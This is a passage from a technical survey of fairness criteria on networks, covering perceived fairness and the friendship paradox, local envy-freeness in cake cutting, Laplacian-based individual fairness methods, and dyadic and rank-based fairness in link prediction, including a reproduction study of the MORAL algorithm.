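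Using the wrong mean can reverse the conclusion. Suppose the bank accepts only B1 among the eight applicants. B1 has two ties, slightly more than the average of 1.75, so acceptance is positively correlated with degree, and the degree-weighted mean of 2/14 = 0.143 is above the acceptance rate of 0.125. But B1's neighbours are A1, with three ties, and B2, with two, so B1's weight is 1/3 + 1/2 = 0.83. The plain mean of neighbour averages is therefore 0.83 / 8 = 0.104, which means that, on average, applicants see a lower acceptance rate among their neighbours than in the population.

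Evtushenko and Kleinberg prove that such reversals can occur however close the correlation with degree is to 1, though the network must grow as the correlation approaches 1. The signs always agree in a star, but few networks have this property, and only two of 100,000 random ten-node networks did. They also studied 100 school Facebook networks, measuring the share of each person's friends who reported the same gender as that person. In nine networks, this share was positively correlated with degree, yet its average was lower among people's friends than among the people themselves.

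Reversals may be uncommon for attributes that matter in practice. *The friendship paradox in real and model networks* (2020) derives the same condition, that an attribute must correlate with the sum of the neighbours' reciprocal degrees, and predicts that most attributes that correlate with degree will meet it. But when Evtushenko and Kleinberg (2024), in *A comprehensive generalization of the Friendship Paradox to weights and attributes*, assigned attributes at random, with no connection to the network, the paradox failed about half the time. An auditor who wants to know whether people see too much success around them therefore has to check the particular network.

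### Envy between neighbours

Economists have an older criterion based on comparison. A division of goods is envy-free if nobody would rather have someone else's share. Abebe, Kleinberg and Parkes (2016), in *Fair Division via Social Comparison*, restrict this to neighbours. They study "cake cutting", the division of a good whose parts different people may value differently, such as land. If V_i is person i's valuation, with the whole cake worth 1, and A_j is the share of person j, a division is

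- locally envy-free if V_i(A_i) ≥ V_i(A_j) for every neighbour j of i
- locally proportional if V_i(A_i) is at least the average of V_i(A_j) over i's neighbours

Local proportionality closely resembles fairness perception with the plain neighbour average, except that each person judges their neighbours' shares by their own tastes. For yes-or-no decisions that everyone values equally, both local criteria hold exactly when everyone is content, because one accepted neighbour makes a rejected person envious and raises the neighbour average above zero.

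Abebe and colleagues prove that an envy-free division is also locally envy-free on every network, because removing connections only removes comparisons. Local envy-freeness implies local proportionality, since a share at least as good as each neighbour's is at least as good as their average. Envy-free divisions of a cake always exist, so locally envy-free divisions do too.

Global proportionality, which requires each of n people to value their own share at 1/n or more, neither implies local proportionality nor follows from it. Suppose four people sit in a circle, and each knows the two people beside them. Person 1 values only the first and last quarters of the cake, at 1/2 each, while the others value all of it evenly. They cut the cake at 1/8, 3/8 and 5/8 and take the pieces in order. Person 1 values their own piece at 1/4, and the others value theirs at 1/4, 1/4 and 3/8, so the division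 is globally proportional. But person 1 values the pieces of neighbours 2 and 4 at 1/4 and 1/2, an average of 3/8, so the division is not locally proportional. Conversely, someone who places no value on their neighbours' shares meets the local condition with any share, even one they value at less than 1/n.

Abebe and colleagues extend this to any two different connected networks on the same people, showing that some division, under some valuations, is always locally proportional on one network but not on the other. *Cake Cutting on Graphs* (2019) shows that adding ties can make a division locally proportional, although it cannot make one locally envy-free. Someone with a score of 0.5 whose only neighbour has 0.8 is below the neighbours' average. If that person meets someone with 0.1, the average falls to 0.45 and they are above it. An employer could therefore satisfy the criterion by introducing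 dissatisfied employees to colleagues who are worse off.

In the worst case, requiring fewer comparisons does not reduce the total value lost to fairness. Abebe and colleagues compare the highest possible total value with the highest total that a locally envy-free division allows. For every connected network with two-way ties, they find valuations for which this ratio grows at least as fast as √n, the same lower bound that was known for global envy-freeness. In their construction, √n people each want a different part of the cake and everyone else values all of it evenly. Neighbours with the same tastes must get shares they value equally, and this holds along whole chains of such people, so the people who each want one part cannot get much more of the cake than the others. With 10,000 people, the best division has a total value of 100, but they prove that no locally envy-free division can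 exceed 5.

Finding a locally fair division can also be hard. A simple procedure works in some networks where envy runs in one direction. One of the n people cuts the cake into n pieces that they value equally, the others choose in turn, and the cutter takes the last piece. Nobody envies a neighbour if each person chooses before anyone they might envy, which is possible when the ties among the choosers contain no loops. For general networks, *Thou Shalt Covet The Average Of Thy Neighbors' Cakes* (2021) shows that local proportionality can require on the order of n² questions about people's valuations, compared with n log n for global proportionality.

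A loan approval or a place at a conference cannot be divided, so an envy-free outcome may not exist. *Minimum Envy Graphical House Allocation Beyond Identical Valuations* (2026) studies a version of this problem in which each person gets one house and the aim is to minimize total envy across all ties. Among the eight applicants, the bank's decisions create envy across three ties. If it accepted A1, A3, B1 and B2 instead, demographic parity would still hold, only A2 and B3 would envy a neighbour, and visibility would be 0.75 for both groups. This looks better on every measure so far, but the bank would still refuse four of eight equally qualified applicants, only with fewer of them knowing someone it accepted.

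### Is perceived fairness fairness?

There is good evidence that people care how they compare with their peers. In *Inequality at Work*, Card, Mas and colleagues (2011) emailed a random selection of University of California employees about a newspaper website that listed their colleagues' salaries. The email raised the share of employees who used the site from 20% to nearly 50%, and four-fifths of the new users looked up people in their own department. Employees who earned less than the median for their department and type of job became less satisfied and more likely to look for another job, while those above the median became no more satisfied. Only about a fifth of employees answered the survey, but random assignment makes this stronger evidence than a correlation.

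The result supports the neighbourhood expectation axiom over the plausible alternative that people see a colleague's high salary as a sign that they might get a raise too. In that case, low earners should have become more satisfied. But the study measured job satisfaction rather than judgements of fairness, and people do not resent every kind of success. Card and colleagues cite research by Kuhn and others that found people are no less happy after their neighbours win the lottery.

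Lindermayr, Cerrato and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Formal and Perceived Fairness*, go further and define a fair system as one that passes formal checks and also seems fair to the people it makes decisions about. They argue that those people will otherwise not trust the system or regard it as legitimate. People also care about whether they got an explanation, respectful treatment and a chance to object, which acceptance rates do not measure. The framework is at an early stage and has no results yet.

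This argument supports asking people what they think, but fairness perception is calculated from a formula. Masrour and colleagues calculated it for 2,212 papers without surveying any authors. Lindermayr and colleagues expect people's judgements to depend on how they believe a system works and on past experiences such as discrimination, but the formula contains only decisions, ties and true outcomes. It also treats every favourable decision as fair. *Factors Influencing Perceived Fairness in Algorithmic Decision-Making* (2020) notes that research can distinguish favourability from fairness empirically, although it hypothesizes that people who get a favourable outcome will consider an algorithm fairer.

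The formula conflicts with one of the reasons Masrour and colleagues give for it. They observe that when an employer discriminates against a qualified member of an underrepresented group, other members who witness it suffer too. But under the neighbourhood expectation axiom, a neighbour's rejection cannot lower anyone's perception of fairness and may raise it. For example, a woman who got a job always counts as content, even if she watched the employer reject her equally qualified friends.

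The more serious objection is that people can be content because they don't know how others are treated, or because they have learned to expect little. Valet (2018), in *Social Structure and the Paradox of the Contented Female Worker*, notes that women usually consider their wages fairer than men consider theirs, even though women know they earn less. Using German survey data, Valet attributes this to occupational segregation, which limits whom workers can compare themselves with among people of their own gender. This pattern may be fading. *Do women evaluate their lower earnings still to be fair?*, based on European data from 2010 to 2019, found that women were more likely than men in the same country and occupation to call their wages unfairly low. The difference was larger in occupations with many women, which is hard to explain if women there compare themselves mainly with one another.

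Philosophers call the lowering of expectations "adaptive preferences". LibreTexts' *The capability approach and adaptive preferences*, by Ingrid Robeyns, cites Amartya Sen's argument that a hungry and homeless person can be happy after learning to take pleasure in small mercies. Robeyns also warns against seeing such adaptation everywhere, since outsiders can mistake a reasonable trade-off, or an unfamiliar way of living well, for resignation. B4 is content only because B4 cannot see B2, since fairness perception does not depend on anyone lowering their expectations.

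People also see a skewed sample of the population. In *Homophily and minority size explain perception biases in social networks*, Lee, Karimi and colleagues (2017) surveyed 300 people in the United States, Germany and South Korea about how common traits such as smoking were in their countries. Among people whose contacts mostly resembled them, those in the minority tended to overestimate the minority's size, while those in the majority tended to underestimate it. People are likely to misjudge the share of accepted applicants from their contacts too.

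A criterion that depends on what people can see also gives institutions a reason to hide information. Card and colleagues report that about a third of US companies had contracts that barred employees from discussing their pay. They conclude that employers have an incentive to keep pay secret because disclosure upsets low earners more than it pleases high earners. Charpentier suggests more open ways to improve perceptions without changing any decisions, such as encouraging more mixed contacts or publishing comparative statistics. These would help if the decisions are fair, but if they are unfair, accurate statistics would rightly make perceptions worse.

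An auditor should therefore give complaints more weight than contentment. If a decision-maker rejects a qualified applicant but accepts a qualified neighbour, it has treated two similar people differently and should be able to explain why. Limited places may be a sufficient reason, since a conference that accepts 31% of its papers will disappoint many authors even if it discriminates against no one. If a rejected applicant has no accepted neighbour, the auditor learns almost nothing about whether the rejection was fair.

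## Treating similar or connected individuals alike

Individual fairness requires similar people to get similar outcomes, so a rejected loan applicant has a complaint if they know an equally qualified person who got a loan. To apply this requirement to everyone, an auditor must know how similar every two people are, which can be measured from a network. The simplest rule counts two people as similar if they are directly connected. Another common measure, the Jaccard index, divides the number of neighbours two people share by the number of distinct neighbours they have in total.

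These rules can conflict. In the six-person network of the first section, Emil and Finn do not know each other but share their only neighbour, so their Jaccard index is 1. Cleo and Dan know each other but share no neighbours, so their index is 0.

### From pairs to a single score

Kang, He and colleagues (2020), in *InFoRM*, turn any such measure into a fairness criterion. Let S_ij be the similarity of persons i and j, and let Y_i be the outcome for person i, which can be one number or several. They start from the condition

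‖Y_i − Y_j‖² ≤ ε / S_ij for every pair i, j

where ε is a tolerance. This is the Lipschitz condition of the first section with 1/S_ij as the distance and the squared difference between outcomes. The more similar two people are, the less their outcomes may differ, and a pair with a similarity of 0 faces no limit.

Kang and colleagues consider this too strict. Suppose every tie counts as a similarity of 1, decisions are yes or no, and ε is below 1. Then no accepted person may know a rejected one, so in a connected network the bank must accept everyone or nobody. They therefore multiply each condition by S_ij, add up all the pairs and limit only the total:

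bias = Σ S_ij ‖Y_i − Y_j‖² = Tr(Y′LY)

The sum counts each pair once. L is the graph Laplacian, D − S, where D is a diagonal matrix whose entry d_i is the sum of person i's similarities to everyone else. With one number y_i per person, the equality takes four steps:

1. Expanding the square for a pair gives S_ij·y_i² + S_ij·y_j² − 2·S_ij·y_i·y_j.
2. Over all pairs, each y_i² collects a total weight of d_i, so the squares add up to y′Dy.
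3. The remaining terms add up to −y′Sy, because y′Sy counts every pair twice.
4. The total is y′(D − S)y = y′Ly.

If each outcome has several components, the trace (Tr) adds up the results for each component.

When decisions are yes or no and ties are used as similarities, the score is the number of ties between an accepted and a rejected person. If the bank accepts Cleo and Emil, four of the six ties join people with different outcomes, so the score is 4. If it accepts the three women instead, only the tie between Cleo and Dan joins people with different outcomes, so the score is 1.

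A limit on the total lets one pair receive very different outcomes if other pairs stay well within their limits. The score also depends on the scale of the outputs. Halving every output divides the score by four, although everyone keeps the same rank.

### Changing the graph, the model or the results

Kang and colleagues propose three ways to lower the score. The first is to alter the input graph as little as possible while reducing the bias in the model's results, which is slow because the analyst has to rerun the model after every change. The second is to add α times the bias to the quantity that the model minimizes, where α sets the weight of fairness. For spectral clustering, which divides a network into parts with few ties between them, this amounts to adding α times the similarities to the original ties and then running the method as usual.

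The third way leaves the model alone and replaces its results Ȳ with the Y that minimizes

‖Y − Ȳ‖² + α·Tr(Y′LY)

Setting the derivative to zero gives (I + αL)Y = Ȳ, a system of linear equations with exactly one solution. If two connected people have scores of 0.8 and 0.2 and α is 0.5, their new scores are 0.65 and 0.35. Their average stays at 0.5, and the bias falls from 0.36 to 0.09.

Kang and colleagues tested all three on PageRank, a method that scores nodes by their position in a network of links. These are the ranges across five networks of 3,890 to 23,133 nodes, with the Jaccard index as the similarity:

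| What changes | Reduction in bias | Original top 50 still in the top 50 | Running time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input graph | 2–43% | 84–100% | 9–61 minutes |
| Model | 48–62% | 82–94% | 11–32 seconds |
| Results | 27–37% | 90–98% | under 0.05 seconds |

Changing the results takes the fewest resources and does not require access to the model. But overlap with the old top 50 measures how much the ranking changed, not whether it improved. One of the five networks consists of proteins, which cannot be treated unfairly.

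They also prove an upper limit on how far the third way can change the results, and conclude that how much fairness changes the results depends on the structure of the graph. The limit is too loose to give that conclusion much support. For the smallest network, it allows a change more than 60 times the size of the original results, while the equation itself never allows a change larger than the original results. The measured changes were 4–6%.

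### Comparing rankings instead of distances

Dong, Kang and colleagues argued in *Individual Fairness for Graph Neural Networks* (2021) that a Lipschitz condition compares distances on two unrelated scales, which makes the right constant hard to choose. Their method, REDRESS, compares rankings instead. For each person, it ranks everyone else by their similarity to that person, and then by how similar their predictions are to that person's. The predictions are fair if the two rankings agree for everyone.

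A model cannot learn directly from a ranking, because a small change in a prediction usually leaves the order unchanged. REDRESS therefore takes a person i and compares two others, j and m, by their similarity to i. It uses the difference between their predicted similarities to compute the probability that j is closer, and penalizes the model if that probability does not match the true order. To save time, it considers only the ten people whose predictions are closest to i's. In a network of 18,333 researchers, this reduces the number of comparisons from about three trillion to 825,000.

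Rescaling all the distances does not change a ranking, so REDRESS avoids the problem of units. But it does not limit how differently two similar people may fare. If a person scores 0, an identical person scores 0.5 and everyone else scores 1, the first person's ranking is still perfectly correct.

Dong and colleagues tested REDRESS with two kinds of similarity, one based on what nodes contain (such as the words in a researcher's abstracts) and one based on shared neighbours. A score of 100 means the top ten match perfectly. On a network of physicists, REDRESS raised the content score of a standard graph neural network from 34.8 to 43.6, with almost no loss of accuracy. The neighbour score rose from 1.6 to 1.9, a relative gain of 23%, but the two rankings still had almost nothing in common. The same predictions can look moderately fair or very unfair, depending on the definition of similarity.

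### Two cliques

Individual fairness over ties can conflict with demographic parity. For example, a bank might have 50 loans for 100 equally qualified applicants in two groups of 50. Everyone knows everyone else in their own group, forming a clique, and a single tie connects the two groups.

| Accepted in each group | Gap in acceptance rates | Bias score |
|---|---|---|
| 50 and 0 | 100 points | 1 |
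| 45 and 5 | 80 points | about 450 |
| 40 and 10 | 60 points | about 800 |
| 30 and 20 | 20 points | about 1,200 |
| 25 and 25 | 0 points | about 1,250 |

If the bank gives every loan to one group, only the tie between the groups joins an accepted and a rejected person. If it accepts 25 people in each group, each group contains 25 × 25 = 625 such ties. In general, a gap of g between the groups, where 1 is the largest possible gap, gives a score of about 1,250 × (1 − g²). Narrowing the gap therefore always makes the score worse, and an auditor who looked only at the score would prefer the most discriminatory decision available.

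A lottery avoids the conflict only if fairness concerns people's chances of getting a loan, rather than whether they get one. If everyone has a 50% chance, both the gap in chances and the bias in chances are zero. But after the draw, about half of the 2,451 ties connect someone who got a loan with someone who didn't.

The same network can also support the opposite conclusion. Gupta and Dukkipati (2021), in *Consistency of Constrained Spectral Clustering under Graph Induced Fair Planted Partitions*, study clustering, which divides people into groups according to one network, such as consumers with similar purchases. A second network, the representation graph, records who can represent whom, for example because they share a gender or political opinion. Their criterion is

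|C_k ∩ N(i)| / |C_k| = |N(i)| / N for every person i and cluster C_k

where N(i) is the set of i's representatives and N is the number of people. If 30% of all people can represent you, they must make up 30% of every cluster. Similar people should therefore be spread out rather than kept together, which Gupta and Dukkipati describe as a new type of individual fairness.

Suppose the two cliques, without the tie between them, form a representation graph in which each person also represents themselves, and suppose the clusters are "accepted" and "rejected". Only the 25–25 split satisfies the criterion, because when the cliques are separate, the criterion is the same as proportional representation of groups. Restoring the tie makes exact fairness impossible, because the two people it joins would each have 51 representatives and need 25.5 of them in each cluster.

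When the representation graph has no such clear groups, a clustering can be balanced by group and still fail the criterion. *On consistency of constrained spectral clustering under representation-aware stochastic block model* (2022) gives an example in which two equal clusters are balanced by group, yet one node has only one of its six representatives in one of them. Every other node in the example has a similar imbalance.

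Gupta and Dukkipati's algorithm satisfies the criterion only approximately. They tested it on trade among 214 countries, using 182 commodities to decide which countries represent each other and another 182 to cluster them. The algorithm achieved a better ratio of balance to clustering quality than a method that first sorts countries into fixed groups. They also see a privacy benefit, since the algorithm needs the graph but not individuals' attributes. That benefit is small if the graph consists of cliques, because it then reveals exactly which individuals belong to the same group.

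### Is a tie evidence of equal merit?

Individual fairness is supposed to compare people who are alike for the task at hand, and a friendship may have nothing to do with the task. A tie is sometimes relevant, as when two people who did a project together have a good claim to the same bonus. But someone can have a friend who repays loans reliably without doing so themselves. If a bank equalizes the scores of friends, it judges applicants by their associates, a practice that the loan and police-list examples in the second section call into question.

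Smoothing scores over ties can also preserve a gap between groups. Suppose past discrimination has left the two cliques with average scores of 0.7 and 0.3, and the bank corrects the results with α = 0.5, the value in Kang and colleagues' experiments. Within a clique of 50, the correction divides each person's distance from the clique's average by 1 + 50 × 0.5 = 26. A member who was 0.3 above the average ends up only about 0.01 above it. Meanwhile the gap between the cliques shrinks by less than 0.01, because only one tie connects them. The correction erases nearly all the differences between individuals and leaves the discrimination in place. (Dividing similarities by the number of ties makes this less extreme. Individual differences then shrink by about a third, but the gap still barely moves.)

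The result is different in a mixed network. If two groups of equal size have d ties per person, and a share h of each person's ties stays within the group, adding up the equations for each group gives

new gap = old gap / (1 + 2αd(1 − h))

Smoothing reduces the gap between groups least when the network is most segregated. With ten ties per person and α = 0.5, a gap of 0.4 falls to 0.07 if half of the ties cross between groups, falls to 0.2 if a tenth do, and stays at 0.4 if none do.

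The natural response is to compute similarity from features that matter for the task. *Post-processing for Individual Fairness* (Petersen, Yurochkin and colleagues, 2021) does this with the same Laplacian correction. In its example, a model that chooses whom to show an advertisement for a Python programming job picks Charlie and Dave but not Alice, although all three have Python experience. Linking the three because of that experience and then smoothing the model's scores gets Alice the advertisement too. The links can come from a person who judges which candidates are alike or from a distance measure, with no link between pairs beyond a chosen distance.

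The Laplacian correction leaves out distant pairs, which makes it faster and more accurate than enforcing the full Lipschitz condition. In a test that classified words as positive or negative, enforcing the full condition took seven minutes, while the correction took less than a tenth of a second. With settings that gave 95% accuracy, the correction still met every limit on very similar pairs. Enforcing the full condition gave 89% accuracy in the setting Petersen and colleagues used for this comparison.

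They also corrected a language model that guessed people's occupations from short biographies. Before the correction, 94.2% of its guesses stayed the same when the researchers swapped names and gender pronouns. Afterwards, 98.6% did, and accuracy fell from 84.6% to 83.0%. In a test on detecting abusive comments, the share of predictions that stayed the same across 50 identity words, such as "gay" and "muslim", rose from 61% to 84%, while accuracy fell by less than one point. These are large gains in consistency, but a model that gave everyone the same label would be perfectly consistent, and *Individual Fairness Through Reweighting and Tuning* (2024) warns that a model can do well on prediction consistency with little gain in fairness.

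The reply answers the objection about merit, but it also removes most of what made the criterion relational. The links between Alice, Charlie and Dave only show that their attributes match, and the three people might never have met. The model can still be relational, as in the first section's example, where averaging incomes over ties raised Finn's value from 20,000 to 35,000 because of Dan's higher income. If Ana, Bea and Cleo each earn 20,000 too, Bea's value stays at 20,000. This is unequal treatment of equals if similarity is based on income, but not if it is based on ties, because Bea and Finn neither know each other nor share a neighbour. For a model that already uses ties, feature-based similarity is therefore the better test of whether people gain or lose because of whom they know.

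### When only some similarities are known

Measuring similarity by features still requires someone to decide which features matter. People can often judge whether two applicants are alike more easily than how alike they are, but nobody can judge every pair in a large network. *FairExpand* (December 2025) starts with only 20 or 50 known similar pairs and trains a graph neural network with the InFoRM penalty on them. A second model then identifies other pairs that are probably similar, and the method adds ten pairs, two of them chosen at random to reach new parts of the network. It repeats these steps 15 times.

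The tests used six networks, including citations, purchases and photo sharing, where the task was to put each node into the right category. F1 is a measure of classification accuracy with a maximum of 1. Four of the networks gave these results:

| | Ordinary model: F1, bias | InFoRM penalty only: F1, bias | FairExpand: F1, bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coauthor | 0.92, 32,624 | 0.88, 8,021 | 0.78, 2,780 |
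| Amazon | 0.93, 62,277 | 0.85, 8,982 | 0.81, 5,712 |
| Pubmed | 0.87, 2,094 | 0.86, 1,526 | 0.86, 1,425 |
| Cora | 0.86, 360 | 0.85, 239 | 0.85, 261 |

On Coauthor, FairExpand removed 91% of the bias, but F1 fell by 0.14. On Pubmed and Cora, it removed about 30% of the bias with almost no loss of accuracy. Two other methods performed poorly with so few known pairs. On Coauthor, REDRESS had an F1 of only 0.32, and GFairHint, another method published in 2025, had 20 times the bias of the ordinary model.

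*FairExpand* combines the two measures into a balance score, with a weight of 70% on the share of F1 preserved and 30% on the share of bias removed. It reports the best balance on five of the six networks, but the table does not fully support this. Applying the formula to the average results on Amazon gives 0.90 for the InFoRM penalty alone and 0.88 for FairExpand, whereas the reported scores are 0.69 and 0.73. The penalty alone also scores slightly higher in this calculation on Coauthor and Cora. Differences between runs are too small to explain the discrepancy on Amazon.

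Knowledge about similar pairs also probably did not spread through the whole network. On Coauthor, the known and added pairs together involved at most about 175 of 18,333 nodes. The random pairs had a large effect, although nobody had judged them to be similar. Removing them raised the bias score from 2,780 to 5,141 and F1 from 0.78 to 0.82. The penalty may have made all the model's outputs more alike, which lowers the bias score whether or not the outputs for similar people move closer together.

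In the main tests, the similarities came from the same features the model used for its predictions. When the researchers used half the features for each purpose, FairExpand still reduced the bias on Coauthor from 27,114 to 4,023, and F1 fell only to 0.86. But the known pairs again came from a formula, so it remains untested whether 50 judgements by people, who make mistakes and disagree, would work as well.

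## Fairness between pairs in link prediction

Professional networks such as LinkedIn use link prediction to suggest new contacts. A model scores how likely two unconnected people are to form a tie and ranks the highest-scoring pairs first. Each suggestion affects two people, so fairness criteria for link prediction usually compare pairs.

Mattos, Lina and Silva (2025), in *Breaking the Dyadic Barrier*, write that closed circles of men pass on more job leads than circles of women or minorities do. In some models from a 2009 study they cite, white women receive a third fewer leads on average. A service that keeps suggesting men to men would help preserve this gap. The effect can also build up, because accepted suggestions become ties, and the next version of the model learns from them.

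### Same-group and cross-group pairs

Dyadic fairness, the requirement of equal link rates for same-group and cross-group pairs, comes from *On Dyadic Fairness* (2021) by Li, Wang and colleagues. Liu, Chen and Imani (2024), in *Promoting Fairness in Link Prediction with Graph Enhancement*, measure violations by the difference between the two rates. With average scores as the rates, this is

parity gap = |average score of same-group pairs − average score of cross-group pairs|

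They also describe an equal opportunity version, which covers only pairs that are actually linked. A model that reproduced the network of six loan applicants exactly would have a parity gap of 5/6 − 1/9 = 0.72. Its equal opportunity gap would be zero, because it would predict every real link of both kinds.

An earlier criterion, from *Bursting the Filter Bubble* (2020) by Masrour, Wilson and colleagues, looks at the network that results once people accept the suggestions. It uses modularity, a standard measure of how far ties stay within groups:

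Q = Σ over groups [ties within the group / m − (total degree of the group / 2m)²]

Here m is the number of ties. The second term is the share of ties that would fall within the group if people kept their degrees but formed ties at random, so Q is 0 when groups mix as much as they would by chance. For the six applicants, Q is (3/6 − (7/12)²) + (2/6 − (5/12)²) = 0.32. A tie between Emil and Finn would raise it to 0.36, while a tie between Ana and Emil would lower it to 0.20. The criterion favours predictors whose links reduce Q. If reducing Q is the only aim, more mixing is always better, whereas dyadic fairness aims for equal rates.

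Both criteria still depend on attributes, because labeling a pair "same" or "mixed" requires knowing each person's gender. Once pairs are labeled, dyadic fairness is ordinary demographic parity applied to pairs instead of people. The protected group then consists of mixed pairs, each containing one man and one woman, so protecting this group need not protect women.

### What dyadic parity misses

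Suppose a service has 50 men and 50 women, and it scores every male-male pair 0.9, every female-female pair 0.1 and every mixed pair 0.5. There are as many male-male pairs as female-female pairs, so same-gender pairs average 0.5, the same as mixed pairs, and the parity gap is zero. But if the service suggested each pair with a probability equal to its score, a man would get about 69 suggestions and a woman about 30. Like other group criteria, parity between same-gender and mixed pairs can hide differences between subgroups.

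Mattos and colleagues also object that dyadic parity ignores the order of a list, although users mostly look at the top. They add that many methods try to achieve parity by making the model's representation of each person fair, which may not make its predictions about pairs fair. For example, Emil and Finn occupy identical positions in the network. If Finn were a woman, a graph neural network given only the ties would still assign the same score to Dan–Emil, a same-gender pair, and Dan–Finn, a mixed pair.

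They therefore require two properties of a fairness measure:

- It should treat every combination of groups as a separate type of pair, and compare the mix of types among the predictions with the mix among existing links.
- It should depend on rank, with deviations near the top of the list counting more.

Their measure, normalized cumulative KL-divergence (NDKL), comes from earlier work on ranking job candidates:

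NDKL = (1/Z) Σ_k D(p_k ‖ π) / log₂(k + 1)

Here π contains each pair type's share of existing links, p_k contains its share of the first k suggestions, and Z is the sum of the weights 1/log₂(k + 1). D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the sum of p × ln(p/π) over the pair types, which is zero only when p and π are equal.

In an example network, half of the links are male-male (MM), a quarter are female-female (FF) and a quarter are mixed (X). A list of four suggested links contains the types in the same proportions, in one of three orders. The four positions in the list have weights of 1, 0.63, 0.50 and 0.43, from first to last.

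| Order | D after 1 | D after 2 | D after 3 | D after 4 | NDKL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MM, FF, X, MM | 0.69 | 0.35 | 0.06 | 0 | 0.37 |
| MM, MM, FF, X | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.29 | 0 | 0.50 |
| X, FF, MM, MM | 1.39 | 0.69 | 0.06 | 0 | 0.72 |

A criterion that only counts the suggestions of each type gives the same result for all of these lists. NDKL gives them different scores, but the list that puts women first scores worst, because women have fewer of the existing links. No list can reach zero, because the first suggestion is always of one type. Short lists therefore score worse than long ones, and NDKL values are comparable only between lists of the same length.

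### MORAL

Mattos and colleagues also propose an algorithm, MORAL, which builds a list that stays close to π at every position:

1. Train a separate link predictor for each type of pair, using only links of that type.
2. Sort the candidates of each type by score.
3. For the next position in the list, take the best remaining candidate of each type and calculate what D would be after adding it.
4. Add the candidate that gives the smallest D, and repeat.

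With the shares in the example above, this produces the first of the three lists. As long as no type runs out of candidates, π alone determines which type goes in each position, and the scores determine only which pair of that type fills it.

The tests of MORAL used six networks, with gender, age or nationality as the attribute. In one of the six, links join similar customers instead of people who know each other. The measure of accuracy was precision, the share of the top 1,000 suggestions that were real links the model had not seen. MORAL had the lowest NDKL on all six networks, between 0.01 and 0.04, and precision between 0.80 and 1.00. The results also show that dyadic parity can miss unfairness. On a credit network, a competing method called GraphAIR had a parity gap of 0.00 but an NDKL of 0.67.

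### The reproduction

Oldenburg, de Kam and colleagues (2026), in *Fairness in Link Prediction Beyond Demographic Parity*, repeated the study and found that the published code did not match the paper:

- The code computed the target π from the groups of individuals instead of the types of links. In a homophilous network that is half women, the first calculation gives only "50% women", while the second might give 45% male-male, 45% female-female and 10% mixed.
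- It computed the parity gap by the group of one person in each pair, not by whether the two people belonged to the same group.
- MORAL's selection step compared raw counts with π instead of shares.
- The code for NDKL and for splitting the data was missing. The NDKL code that Mattos and colleagues later supplied differed from their formula.
- For two samples from the social network Pokec, the attribute was sometimes gender and sometimes region.

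The confusion over Pokec matters because it changes the target. Mattos and colleagues list 5% of the links in one sample as mixed, whereas Oldenburg and colleagues, using gender, find 54%. The error in the parity gap also weakens the GraphAIR example, because the reported 0.00 may not be a dyadic gap.

The corrected experiments compared MORAL with three older methods. FairAdj, from Li and colleagues, adjusts the weights of existing ties to reduce the parity gap. FairWalk learns from random walks that choose a group before choosing a neighbour. DetConstSort re-ranks a finished list to keep each type near its target share. The table gives the range of results across the six networks, or three for FairAdj, which ran out of memory on the others.

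| | Original NDKL | Original precision | Corrected NDKL | Corrected precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MORAL | 0.01–0.04 | 0.80–1.00 | 0.00–0.01 | 0.75–1.00 |
| DetConstSort | 0.04–0.23 | 0.00–0.55 | 0.01–0.03 | 0.75–1.00 |
| FairWalk | 0.06–0.11 | 0.55–1.00 | 0.02–0.03 | 0.53–1.00 |
| FairAdj | 0.10–0.11 | 0.42–0.54 | 0.01–0.04 | 0.52–0.99 |

Oldenburg and colleagues conclude that the original claims hold. MORAL still has the lowest NDKL, sometimes in a tie, but its lead has nearly disappeared. DetConstSort, applied to the same three predictors, matches MORAL's precision to two decimals on every network. On the German credit network, FairAdj ties with MORAL on NDKL and has higher precision, 0.99 compared with 0.95.

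The test also made a low NDKL easy to achieve. Oldenburg and colleagues sampled the false candidates so that their mix of types matched the mix among real links, so the whole pool already had the target proportions. With three types, the expected divergence after k random picks is roughly 1/k, so a list in random order would have an NDKL of about 0.02 over 1,000 positions. Most of the competing methods score about the same. A real service chooses among all unconnected pairs, whose mix can be very different. In the example of the six applicants, one of the six existing ties is mixed, compared with eight of the nine unconnected pairs.

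Oldenburg and colleagues checked whether MORAL does well only because it minimizes the same quantity that NDKL measures. They added a second measure, which calculates the position-weighted share of each type once over the whole list and compares these shares with π. MORAL's lead was larger on this measure. But an algorithm that chooses types to match π will do well on any measure of distance from π, and they acknowledge that the check does not extend to other definitions of fairness.

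Their evidence that dyadic parity misses bias in rankings has a similar weakness. They computed the parity gap from the average scores of only the pairs at the top of the list, where nearly all scores are high. By this calculation, a list of 999 same-gender pairs and one mixed pair would have almost no gap if the model scored them all at about 0.99. Comparing the rates at which the model selects the two kinds of pair would normally reveal the imbalance. The example with scores of 0.9, 0.1 and 0.5 is better evidence because it does not depend on how the list is cut.

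### Stronger homophily and more groups

Oldenburg and colleagues also ran MORAL on artificial networks of 1,000 people. They varied the minority's share from 5% to 50%, and separately varied how strongly each group preferred its own members. Precision tended to fall as homophily rose, because the predictor for mixed pairs had fewer links to learn from. NDKL was highest when about 60% of links fell within groups, though it stayed small throughout.

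They suggest that rankings are most varied at this level of homophily. The peak may also come partly from how the penalty is calculated. The first suggested link always adds a penalty of at least ln(1/largest share). This minimum is highest when the three link types are equally common, which means that two-thirds of links fall within groups.

With g groups there are g(g + 1)/2 types of pair, and MORAL needs a predictor for each. Oldenburg and colleagues divided the people in a credit network into up to ten age groups, which gives up to 55 types. Precision stayed between 0.97 and 1.00, but NDKL rose steadily with the number of types. The parity gap stayed around 0.0001 throughout, because it is always calculated from the same two categories of pair.

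### Preserving a biased network

A perfect NDKL score means only that suggested links have the same mix of types as existing links. Oldenburg and colleagues stress that this prevents a model from amplifying the bias in a network but does not correct it. Suppose a profession has equal numbers of men and women, but past exclusion has left it with 90% male-male links, 5% mixed and 5% female-female. A list of 100 suggested pairs that matches these proportions exactly has 185 places for men and 15 for women, so the average man gets about 12 times as many suggestions as the average woman.

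Dyadic parity would detect this, because the service suggests 95 same-gender pairs and only 5 mixed ones, although slightly more than half of the possible pairs in the profession are mixed. Each measure detects a disparity that the other misses. NDKL works with any target, so an auditor could replace the existing mix with, for example, each type's share of all possible pairs. It is harder to decide which target is fair. Mattos and colleagues' two properties require the existing mix, but the paper gives little argument for that choice.

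### Fairness at a fixed distance

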